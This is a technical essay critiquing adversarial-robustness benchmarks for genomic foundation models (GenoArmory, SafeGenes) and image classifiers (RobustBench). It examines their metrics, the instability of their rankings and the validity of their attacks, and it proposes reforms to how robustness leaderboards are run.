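| Parameters | 117 million | 2.5 billion | 100 million | 100 million | 4 million |
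| BERT-Attack | 96.2% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| TextFooler | 92.4% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 99.5% | 88.5% |
| PGD | 38.3% | 38.2% | 34.4% | 36.6% | 47.9% |
| FIMBA | 39.9% | 37.7% | 36.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% |
| Mean of the four | 66.7% | 68.1% | 66.8% | 69.2% | 66.6% |

BERT-Attack alone removes at least 96% of every model's accuracy, so the other three attacks can barely change the worst-case result. If BERT-Attack's edits are valid, all five models have almost no robustness at this perturbation budget.

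The paper doesn't state the budget. It refers readers to an appendix for implementation details, but the appendix lists only the model versions. The attack settings are in parameter files that come with the code, and the package's example looks for those files on the research group's computing cluster.

### A ranking that changes with the choice of attacks

Mean success rates run from 66.6% to 69.2%, a spread of 2.6 points. Luo and colleagues ran each test with three random seeds and report a "variance" of at most 2%. If this means a standard deviation of up to two points for each attack, the mean of four attacks would typically vary by up to one point from seed to seed. The means for DNABERT-2, NT2 and HyenaDNA lie within 0.14 points of one another, so these three models are tied. The gap between the first and last models may be larger than seed variation, but it depends heavily on which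 attacks are included in the mean.

| Attacks in the mean | Most robust model | Least robust model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four | HyenaDNA, 66.6% | GenomeOcean, 69.2% |
| Without BERT-Attack | HyenaDNA, 55.6% | GenomeOcean, 59.1% |
| Without PGD | HyenaDNA, 72.9% | GenomeOcean, 80.1% |
| Without TextFooler | NT2, 56.8% | HyenaDNA, 59.3% |
| Without FIMBA | DNABERT-2, 75.6% | HyenaDNA, 78.7% |

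Leaving out a single attack can move HyenaDNA from first place to last. Luo and colleagues instead average each model's ranks under the four attacks, and by that measure NT2 is the most robust.

*GENEB*, which compares the ordinary performance of 40 genomic models on 100 tasks, finds that aggregate leaderboards are similarly unstable.

### PGD works on some HyenaDNA classifiers and not on others

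PGD's average success rate of 47.9% on HyenaDNA combines two very different groups of results. PGD removed between 90% and 97% of the model's accuracy on 12 datasets, and between 0% and 25% on the other 14. On DNABERT-2, by contrast, most of PGD's success rates lie between 32% and 46%.

One of the datasets on mouse transcription factors has the most extreme results.

| Attack on HyenaDNA | Accuracy removed |
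| --- | --- |
| BERT-Attack | 100.00% |
| FIMBA | 40.79% |
| TextFooler | 0.74% |
| PGD | 0.00% |

BERT-Attack made this classifier fail on every sequence, so the low figures for TextFooler and PGD are poor evidence that it is robust. PGD may have used a tighter limit than BERT-Attack, but that doesn't easily explain why PGD removed 91% of the accuracy on another mouse dataset of the same kind. Perhaps some of the fine-tuned copies have gradient masking, or the step size suits only some of them. Rerunning PGD on the 14 resistant classifiers with more steps, and then with an unlimited budget, would test these explanations and take little compute.

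The paper also ranks the five models on each dataset. HyenaDNA comes last on the 12 datasets where PGD worked and first or second on the other 14.

PGD's results on the other four models also need checking. A two-class model whose accuracy falls from 80% on clean inputs to chance, 50%, loses 37.5% of its accuracy, close to the 34% to 38% in the table. Accuracy that falls only to chance suggests a weak attack, which may be corrupting the input without pushing the model towards the wrong label. The paper's tables omit the clean accuracy needed to check this explanation.

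### Explanations that the five models can't test

Luo and colleagues conclude that classification models are more robust than generative ones. They count only one of the five models, GenomeOcean, as generative, and they fine-tuned it as a classifier like the rest. Its mean attack success rate is just 1.1 points above NT's, and it did better under PGD than three of the other four models. HyenaDNA, which also learned by predicting the next letter, as generative models do, has the lowest mean of the five.

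An earlier abstract, listed on 1 May 2025 for *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), describes a benchmark with the same numbers of models, attacks and defences. Its main finding was instead that transformers, the architecture of the other four models, are more robust than HyenaDNA. The current table doesn't support that either. Even if it did, the difference could be due to size rather than architecture, because HyenaDNA is about 25 times smaller than the smallest transformer tested and about 600 times smaller than the largest.

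As a third explanation, Luo and colleagues suggest that DNABERT-2 and NT2 are more robust than NT because they use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds tokens of different lengths from common letter combinations. But NT2 doesn't use BPE; like NT, it cuts DNA into blocks of six letters. GenomeOcean does use BPE, and attacks on it have the highest mean success rate.

*The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) also gives little reason to think that BPE protects a model. It changed 1% of the letters in synthetic DNA at random and measured how similar each model's internal representations remained. DNABERT-2 scored 0.449, while four versions of the original DNABERT, which uses tokens of fixed length, scored between 0.91 and 0.93. However, random changes aren't attacks, and DNABERT-2 differs from its predecessor in more than its tokeniser. Attacking the four DNABERT versions with the same limit on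 the number of letters changed would better test whether token length matters, because they are almost the same size (86 to 89 million parameters) and differ mainly in token length, from three to six letters.

### Whether the edited DNA keeps its label

BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace whole tokens. In NT and NT2, one token usually covers six letters, and a transcription factor often recognises a site of only six to twelve letters. A single replacement can therefore remove most of the binding site. If it does, "does not bind" becomes the right answer, but the benchmark would still count it as a mistake.

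Luo and colleagues describe their adversarial examples as indistinguishable from the originals but report no test of this. They also find that the attacks often change biologically important regions, which they take as a sign that the models have learned meaningful features. That may be true, but the same result would be expected if the attacks often destroy the feature that makes the label correct.

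The analysis counts how often BERT-Attack changes each token. Comparing the changed positions with known binding sites and promoter motifs would be more informative. Using the released examples, an evaluator could discard every altered sequence with a damaged motif and recompute the attack success rates. The remaining edits could still change the true label, but the new rates would show how much of the reported 96% to 99.9% success depends on edits that are probably invalid.

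### Defence success that includes undefended models

Luo and colleagues score defences by a "defence success rate" (DSR), which they define as the relative recovery in accuracy after applying the defence. But their table also gives a DSR for models with no defence, such as 61.7% for DNABERT-2 under PGD, which doesn't fit that definition. The figure is 100% minus the ASR, so DSR appears to measure the share of clean accuracy that remains under attack.

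This table averages DSR over the five models.

| Defence | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0% | 5.3% | 60.9% |
| Adversarial training on TextFooler examples | 1.2% | 37.1% | 75.6% |
| Adversarial training on GenoAdv | 2.5% | 37.6% | 75.2% |
| FreeLB | 2.0% | 33.3% | 77.0% |
| ADFAR | 7.3% | 49.8% | 69.9% |

Every defence helps against TextFooler and PGD, but none helps much against BERT-Attack. The best, ADFAR, leaves 7.3% of clean accuracy on average. It's unclear whether a defended model's DSR is relative to its own clean accuracy or to that of the undefended model. If it's relative to the defended model's, a defence that ruined clean accuracy could still score well.

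Luo and colleagues used BERT-Attack, TextFooler and FIMBA to create GenoAdv, a set of adversarial examples for adversarial training. They report a 34.71% improvement over training on TextFooler examples alone. Yet across all 15 combinations of model and attack, average DSR rises by only 0.47 points, from 38.0% to 38.4%.

The larger figure probably comes from averaging relative changes. In relative terms, DSR rises by 102% under BERT-Attack (from 1.2% to 2.5%), rises by 1.5% under TextFooler, and falls by 0.5% under PGD. These changes average 34.4%, close to the published figure. About 70% of the gain under BERT-Attack comes from HyenaDNA, whose DSR rose from 0.8% to 5.2%.

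GenoAdv helped in 12 of the 15 combinations, so it may be slightly better than TextFooler examples alone. The median change was just under one point, and the largest was a loss, from 82.0% to 75.6% for NT2 under PGD.

### Were the attacks rerun?

According to the paper, Luo and colleagues tested the defences "against adversarial examples generated by these attacks". They may have attacked each defended model anew, or they may have reused examples made for the undefended model, which would test only whether those examples transfer to the defended ones.

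GenomeOcean with ADFAR has a DSR of 46.2% under TextFooler, which is hard to explain in either case. The figure is again an average of two extremes, since the model kept all of its accuracy on 12 datasets and almost none on the other 14. A classifier that gives every sequence the same label would also keep all of its accuracy, but it would do so under any attack, and BERT-Attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero on 10 of the 12. On those 10 datasets, TextFooler must have missed failures that BERT-Attack found.

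The same question applies to quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computation. Luo and colleagues quantised two models to 8 bits.

| Model and attack | ASR before | ASR after ordinary quantisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNABERT-2, BERT-Attack | 96.2% | 59.5% |
| DNABERT-2, TextFooler | 92.4% | 19.9% |
| NT, BERT-Attack | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| NT, TextFooler | 98.2% | 66.6% |

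They conclude that quantisation strengthens the models, possibly because it creates flat regions where small changes to the input have no effect. Replaying adversarial inputs made against the original model could produce the same pattern. Both attacks stop as soon as the prediction flips, so rounding the model's numbers may be enough to restore the correct label. An attacker who has the quantised model can search for new inputs that fool it. The table doesn't show that quantisation is a defence, because that would require rerunning the attacks on the quantised model and reporting its clean accuracy.

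The figures also differ slightly from the main results, where TextFooler's success rate on the unquantised NT is 96.7%, not 98.2%. Luo and colleagues conclude that OutEffHop, a special quantisation method, leaves models less robust than the ordinary method does. Attacks succeed more often against models quantised with OutEffHop in all four comparisons, but by less than two percentage points in three of them.

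### SafeGenes and the effect of one amino acid

*SafeGenes* (Zhan and Moore, 2025) also studies genomic foundation models, but its models take protein sequences as input. They belong to the ESM family and were trained to predict hidden amino acids. Zhan and Moore fine-tuned them to predict whether a variant, a protein with one amino acid replaced, causes disease. They used public collections of variants linked to inherited heart conditions (cardiomyopathies and arrhythmias).

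Each model reads the normal protein and the variant, and the score is the difference between the two:

λ = |PLL(normal) − PLL(variant)|

PLL(s) = sum over positions i of log P(sᵢ | s)

The pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) is high when the model gives high probabilities to the amino acids in the sequence. The probability that the variant is harmful is 2σ(λ) − 1, where σ is the logistic function. This probability is 0 when λ = 0 and reaches one half when λ is about 1.1.

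Swapping letters makes little sense as an attack here, because the task is to predict the effect of one replaced amino acid, and replacing another would produce a different variant with its own correct answer. Zhan and Moore instead alter the embeddings. One of their attacks is a single FGSM step with ε = 0.01, and the other is a soft prompt, a set of ten trainable vectors placed in front of both proteins. The targeted form of the soft prompt makes harmless variants look harmful.

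AUC, the main score, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful variant gets a higher λ than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPR summarises what fraction of the flagged variants are harmful as the model flags more variants.

| Attack | Heart condition | Score | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, test of training-set sizes | Cardiomyopathy | AUC | 0.78 | 0.73 |
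| FGSM, separate curve | Cardiomyopathy | AUC | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| FGSM | Arrhythmia | AUC | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Targeted soft prompt | Cardiomyopathy | AUPR | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Targeted soft prompt | Arrhythmia | AUPR | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The first two rows describe the same attack on the same disease, but the loss is 5 points in one and 18 in the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The soft prompt can affect individual variants much more than these averages suggest. For some harmless variants, it raised λ by more than 1.0, enough to increase a variant's probability of being harmful from 5% to 50%.

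It is unclear what the soft-prompt attacker controls. In one passage the attack updates the model's weights along with the prompt, in another it updates only the prompt, and in a third it trains the prompt together with the final classification layer. An attacker who retrains the model has made a worse model rather than found a weakness in the original. Even if only the prompt changes, its vectors needn't correspond to any amino acids, so someone who can only submit protein sequences couldn't carry out the attack.

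A later version of the study seems to add the model ProteinBERT. According to a second-hand summary, *2025 SafeGenes Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Genomic Foundation Models* (2026), FGSM lowered ProteinBERT's AUC from 0.762 to 0.429, which is worse than guessing, but lowered ESM1b's only from 0.810 to 0.780. If these figures are right, these two models differ far more under this attack than GenoArmory's five do on average.

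### Why GenoArmory and SafeGenes can't be compared

GenoArmory and SafeGenes share no models, tasks or perturbation budgets, and their scores measure different things. Comparing GenoArmory's 99% attack success rates with the loss of a few AUC points in SafeGenes therefore can't show that protein models are much more robust than DNA models.

Take four invented variants and call a variant harmful if λ is above 1.1.

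| Variant | λ before | λ after an attack that adds 1.0 | Correct label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Harmless |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Harmless |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Harmful |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Harmful |

The attack makes the model call both harmless variants harmful, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. GenoArmory would report an ASR of 50%. AUC stays at 1.0 because every harmful variant still scores higher than every harmless one. A laboratory that uses a fixed threshold would have a serious problem that AUC doesn't show.

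Reporting both scores in both benchmarks would remove this obstacle, but the attacks would still differ in what they may change. BERT-Attack can replace many letters, while FGSM shifts every embedding slightly without producing a real sequence, and no formula converts one attack's budget into the other's.

### Two or three letters at a time

Attacks based on the structure of DNA predate GenoArmory. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models* (2024) attacked DNABERT-2, the Nucleotide Transformer and GROVER by changing single letters or codons (the three-letter units that encode amino acids) and by back-translation. Luo and colleagues mention such attacks in their introduction, but later call FIMBA the only attack designed for genomics.

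Krishnan and Rangarajan restricted the changes further in *Enhancing Genomic Foundation Model Robustness through Iterative Black-Box Adversarial Training* (2025), which began as a 48-hour hackathon project. They attacked a DNABERT-2 promoter classifier with a genetic search that uses only the model's outputs. The search keeps the proportion of G and C close to the original, avoids known motifs, and favours swaps between A and G or between C and T, which are common in evolution. It also penalises larger numbers of edits but sets no strict limit.

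Krishnan and Rangarajan's attack succeeded on 20% to 50% of the sequences, depending on the target and the round of testing, and often needed to change only two or three of the 300 letters. They count an attack as successful if the model's confidence drops far enough, even if the predicted label stays the same, so the share of labels that flipped may be lower. In GenoArmory, BERT-Attack removed 84% to 97% of DNABERT-2's accuracy on the three datasets of 300-letter promoters. The stricter rules on the first attack may account for much of the gap, but the classifiers also differ, because Krishnan and Rangarajan trained only the final layer of theirs.

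They then added 25 to 60 adversarial sequences per round to the training data, less than 0.2% of the total, and retrained the final layer. The attack success rate rose at first and later fell, while clean accuracy stayed above 90%. They attacked the updated model again in each round, which is a better test than replaying old examples, but a longer search might still succeed against the final version.

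Krishnan and Rangarajan acknowledge that their rules are stand-ins for biological function and don't guarantee that an edited promoter still works. They suggest laboratory tests as a next step. Their approach is still the most convincing of the three because it limits the edits before counting the failures.

Other researchers have since tested plausible changes more widely. *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations* reports 2,128 experiments on 11 models across seven biological tasks and finds most of the models vulnerable. Models for cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging molecules, were among the exceptions and remained surprisingly robust even in the worst case.

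With GenoArmory's released classifiers, a stricter comparison of DNA models would take fairly little computation. Suppose the rules allow an attacker at most two swaps, each between A and G or between C and T. A sequence of 300 letters then has 300 variants with one swap and 44,850 with two. Checking every variant of 200 promoters would take about nine million calls per model, which is feasible for models of this size. This would give each model's exact robust accuracy on those promoters under these rules. Biologists would still have to test a sample of the successful edits in cells to find out how many of the altered sequences are still promoters.

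## How a robustness leaderboard differs from a performance leaderboard

A classifier that labels 900 of 1,000 test sequences correctly today will do the same next year, so its clean accuracy can stay on a leaderboard indefinitely. Its measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower the measured figure at any time without any change to the model.

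Suppose model E joined a leaderboard in 2024 with 60% robust accuracy, and model F joins in 2026 with 57% under the same attacks plus a new one. E ranks first until the organisers run the new attack on it and its score falls to 52%, below F's. E had led only because it faced an easier test. Every score therefore needs a date and a list of the attacks used, and old entries need retesting when a new attack appears.

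Retesting old entries against a new attack can take far more computation than adding a classifier to a performance leaderboard, which takes one forward pass per test input. Running one new attack on 98 models and 10,000 images, with AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes per image, takes up to two billion passes. It also requires the weights of every old entry.

Performance leaderboards change too. In March, Android Developers (2026) launched Android Bench, which compares AI models, then added GPT-5.3-Codex in April, archived that model in June and moved the benchmark to a different framework in July. A change of test software can raise or lower a performance score, whereas a new valid attack within a fixed perturbation set can only lower the best known robust accuracy.

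### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench gives every image classifier the same test, so readers don't have to rely on each developer's own evaluation, which can be badly wrong even in leading venues. The developers of Sabre, a defence accepted at a top security conference in 2024, claimed to have cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that they omitted adaptive attacks and reported higher accuracy under attack than without it. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack should never exceed clean accuracy.

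Each of RobustBench's adversarial tracks assumes a white-box attacker with one fixed budget. In the main tracks, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and up to 4/255 on ImageNet. To list a model, Croce and colleagues require a public paper and the model's weights, which developers may share privately, and then run AutoAttack themselves. They can list a model without its weights if its developers have run AutoAttack, but they mark it "unverified" and may remove it later.

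RobustBench excludes randomised models and other defences that AutoAttack handles badly, which has a large effect on its rankings. An archived Papers with Code leaderboard, *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10*, ranks a randomised defence from 2021 first with 82.6% under AutoAttack, about nine points above the best model on RobustBench. Croce and colleagues accept that their restrictions may bias RobustBench, and plan to lift them once a reliable standard test exists for such defences. Until then, the exclusion seems right, because a score from an unreliable test would mislead more readers than a missing entry.

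RobustBench also flags suspicious results. AutoAttack issues a warning if its black-box component lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this rule because AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of the classifier they attacked again from 30 starting points.

Outside researchers can submit stronger attacks to RobustBench, which shows the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations and received too few. AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, gives every RobustBench entry at least one competent test even if no outside researcher evaluates it.

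Researchers can download most of the models from a library called the Model Zoo, which helps people who design attacks as well as those who build defences. Before the library existed, attack designers often tested new attacks on only two well-known defended models. On one of these, the best and second-best attacks differed by just 0.03 points, so the comparison was weak evidence of which attack was better in general.

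### RobustBench in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench tracks. The main CIFAR-10 track has 98 of them, none published after 2024. As of September 2025, Croce and colleagues had last updated the code that March and the installable package that April. Researchers still use RobustBench as a reference, but its ranking has changed little recently.

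Two papers from mid-2026 name different leaders on CIFAR-10. Bunzel ranks a network with an add-on called MeanSparse first, at 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The project page of Croce and colleagues also lists Bartoldson's network first, at 73.71%, and the MeanSparse network at 73.10%. Bunzel probably used the AutoAttack column, whereas the project page lists the best known robust accuracy.

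MeanSparse removes small variations from the internal features of a network that has already had adversarial training. Its developers reported that it raised one such network's AutoAttack accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%. The project page now lists that network at 71.07% without MeanSparse and 68.94% with it, so the apparent gain under AutoAttack has become a loss of about two points. This reversal shows why readers need the second column, though it doesn't prove that MeanSparse makes the network less robust, because researchers may have attacked the original network less thoroughly.

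The 0.61-point gap between the top two networks may also be due to chance. With 10,000 test images, the 95% interval around a score of 73.71% extends about 0.9 points to either side, and only a paired comparison could show whether the two networks differ. Small changes to the test can also shift scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out one of AutoAttack's four components and used a quarter of the test images, which gave scores about half a point above the leaderboard's. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten are about that size or smaller.

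### Is the standard test too strong?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically large because a simple detector can spot them. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to measure the strength of an image's coarse and fine patterns, then passes these measurements to a standard classifier. They multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of altered images that the detector missed. The table shows the results for the version of the detector that sees only the images.

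| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that fools the model, while nothing in AutoAttack rewards using less than the full perturbation budget. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and still found AutoAttack easier to detect, so the budget can't fully explain the difference in detectability.

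However, none of these attacks tried to avoid the detector. An attacker who knew about it could search for changes that fool both the classifier and the detector, so the table doesn't show that detection would protect a real system. The classifier was also an undefended network, which much smaller changes can fool, whereas RobustBench exists to rank defended ones. The detector also rejected some unaltered images. Its scores imply that it rejected about 8% of them, if the CIFAR-10 test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered images.

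The criticism about resolution is stronger. If an attacker changes every value in an image by 8/255, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images is four times as large at 128 by 128 pixels as at 32 by 32. A larger image therefore gives a detector more evidence of the attack. Pathology slides can be thousands of pixels wide, so a benchmark for them shouldn't adopt the CIFAR-10 budget without checking what changes of that magnitude look like on such large images.

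*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 comparison of 326 image models, used FGSM and PGD as its main robustness test because AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. The average score, measured as a share of clean accuracy, was 0.20 under the weaker attacks and 0.04 under AutoAttack. Scores this low make it harder to distinguish between ordinary models, which the study compared on nine qualities at once.

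But the weaker attacks found differences that AutoAttack didn't confirm:

| Training | Score under FGSM and PGD | Score under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (19 models) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A longer recipe called A1, without adversarial training (19 models) | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial (11 models) | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A1 looks almost as good as adversarial training under FGSM and PGD, but nearly all of its advantage disappears under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained models score higher under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD, so the two tests probably used different budgets, but the A1 models' collapse is no less serious. Lowering AutoAttack's budget until the scores spread out would have been better than using weaker attacks.

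### What a single rank leaves out

RobustBench shows clean accuracy but ranks models by robust accuracy. Bunzel's main complaint is that readers can't see how much a defence lowers clean accuracy, because the table has no undefended model of the same design for comparison. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 points lower than that of a matched ordinary model, depending on the track. About half of the matches were only approximate, and with exact matches alone the gap was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

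The best choice also depends on how often attacks happen. MixedNUTS, sixth on the project page, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.68% and 73.71% for the leader. If q is the share of inputs that an attacker alters, MixedNUTS gives more correct answers when

1.51 × (1 − q) > 4.00 × q

which means when q is below about 27%. For a laboratory that expects few attacks, the model in sixth place would be the better choice of the two.

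A higher robust accuracy can also mean less than it seems. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) estimated how common successful perturbations are around each image, not only whether one exists. It found that many improvements on robustness benchmarks come from removing the few remaining adversarial examples around inputs that were already "almost robust". Such an improvement matters against an attacker, who needs only one adversarial example, but it may do little for a laboratory worried about rare natural errors.

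### Fitting the attack suite

A public suite of fixed attacks is easy to optimise against. Developers can train a model on the suite's attacks. The tabular model hardened with CAPGD, for example, withstood CAPGD but not the stronger CAA. Developers can also build many versions of a defence, test each with AutoAttack and submit the one with the highest score. Even if all the versions are equally robust, this tends to select the one on which AutoAttack works worst.

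This can happen without anyone intending it, because researchers naturally keep the ideas that improve their test results and drop the rest. The field does the same when it publishes mainly the defences that score well. Such selection could explain the drop in MeanSparse's scores, although the drop could also have other causes.

Selection also affects performance leaderboards. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. When a company tests many variants and publishes only the best result, that result reflects luck as well as quality.

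Training on test data and fitting a classifier to an attack suite are different problems that need different remedies. A language model that has memorised the answers to an exam will do worse on new questions of the same difficulty, so new questions expose it. But a classifier fitted to an attack suite will look just as robust on new inputs, because the suite is just as weak against it there, so only a different attack can expose it.

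Robustness claims are in one respect easier to check than performance claims. An outsider may need access to a company's training data to prove that it trained on test questions, but can disprove a robustness score with enough valid adversarial examples, which anyone with the model can check.

### Which remedies work

Held-out attacks address the problem most directly. The organisers keep some attacks private and run them on every submission, so developers can't train against them. However, outsiders can't repeat a secret attack, and developers who submit often can still learn from the scores. Organisers can limit the number of submissions, publish the adversarial examples that the secret attack finds so that outsiders can confirm every failure, and release the attack itself after a year or two when a new one replaces it.

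Rotating the test data prevents developers from tuning a model to particular inputs or to a published noise pattern, but they can still tune it to the attack algorithm. Each rotation also requires retesting all the old models to keep their scores comparable with the new ones. For most robustness benchmarks, adding new attacks is probably more useful than adding new data.

Bounties pay outsiders to break an entry. They suit robustness well because the organisers can easily verify a successful attack. They can also attract a lot of effort. An attack contest at a large computer vision conference in 2021 drew 1,681 teams. But people will concentrate on famous or easy targets, and an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of robustness unless the organisers know that somebody competent tried.

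Organisers have to check outside attacks as strictly as they check defences. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes a published attack that was supposed to stay within 8/255 but changed some pixels by up to 160/255, 20 times the limit. When the attack was kept within the limit, the defence kept some of its robustness. If a leaderboard had accepted the original result, the organisers would have had to raise the model's score again after finding the error.

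Reporting tiers would show how thoroughly people have tested each model. RobustBench's "unverified" label and second column already go some way towards this. A fuller version could look like this:

| Tier | Testing so far | What readers can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified | Only the developers have run the attacks | Very little until someone repeats the test |
| Standard | The organisers have run the current suite | How the model compares with others under the same suite |
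| Challenged | An independent team has also spent a stated amount of time and compute on an adaptive attack | A more reliable upper bound |
| Certified | A proof covers some of the test inputs | A lower bound on robust accuracy |

A model can belong to both of the last two tiers. Tiers also separate thoroughly attacked models from untested ones, so developers have less reason to avoid scrutiny. Within a tier, the organisers can list models as tied when a paired comparison doesn't distinguish them. Tiers take little effort to add and fix the most misleading feature of a single ranking, so they seem the best place to start. Held-out attacks seem the best next step if the organisers can maintain them.

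### Running a leaderboard in a small field

A benchmark for DNA models or weather-forecasting models can't rely on having as many attackers as image classifiers have. If only a handful of people know how to attack a DNA model, its score may have stood for two years because nobody tried to lower it. The organisers should therefore also list failed attempts, with the time and compute spent on each. AI agents that write attacks could partly make up for the shortage of human attackers.

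Having few models makes retesting easier. GenoArmory has five models, most of them small, and 26 datasets, which gives 130 fine-tuned classifiers. Its developers could retest them all when a new attack appears and publish a dated report once a year. That would suit the field better than a live ranking, because there are only five models to rank and three of them are tied.

Checking whether an attack is valid is harder for DNA sequences than for photographs. In a bounty for image classifiers, software can measure the change to an image and confirm that the model mislabels it in seconds. A claimed break of a promoter classifier may need a biologist's opinion or a laboratory test. Software can reject edits that break clear rules, and the organisers can then send a random sample of the rest to experts. If 300 successful edits pass the software check and biologists find 40 of 50 sampled edits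 valid, about 240 of the 300 are probably valid, with a 95% interval from roughly 200 to 265. A bounty could pay part of the reward after the software check and the rest after the experts' decision.

In a small field, the people who build the benchmark often propose defences as well. Luo and colleagues created both GenoArmory and GenoAdv, a training set whose reported benefit is much larger than the average gain in their own results. This discrepancy need not imply bad faith, because people who choose the attacks, the metric and the defence tend to notice problems that make their defence look bad more readily than problems that make it look good.

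RobustBench has a milder form of this conflict. Three of its organisers, Sehwag, Debenedetti and Andriushchenko, are lead authors of entries on the CIFAR-10 list, the highest of which ranks 22nd. Outsiders can check these results because the code and weights are public. A smaller benchmark should go further by having another laboratory attack the organisers' own defence and letting it publish whatever it finds. The organisers should also fix the metric and the threat model before they develop the defence. Two groups with competing models could test each other's, since each has a reason to look for weaknesses.

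Somebody also has to maintain the records after the original team moves on. Every Eval Ever (Batzner, Nelaturu, Stachura et al., 2026) is a shared format for evaluation results, with a public database that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Storing the result for each input is optional in this format, but a robustness benchmark should require it. If nobody takes over, the organisers should mark the table as archived and give the date of the last retest.
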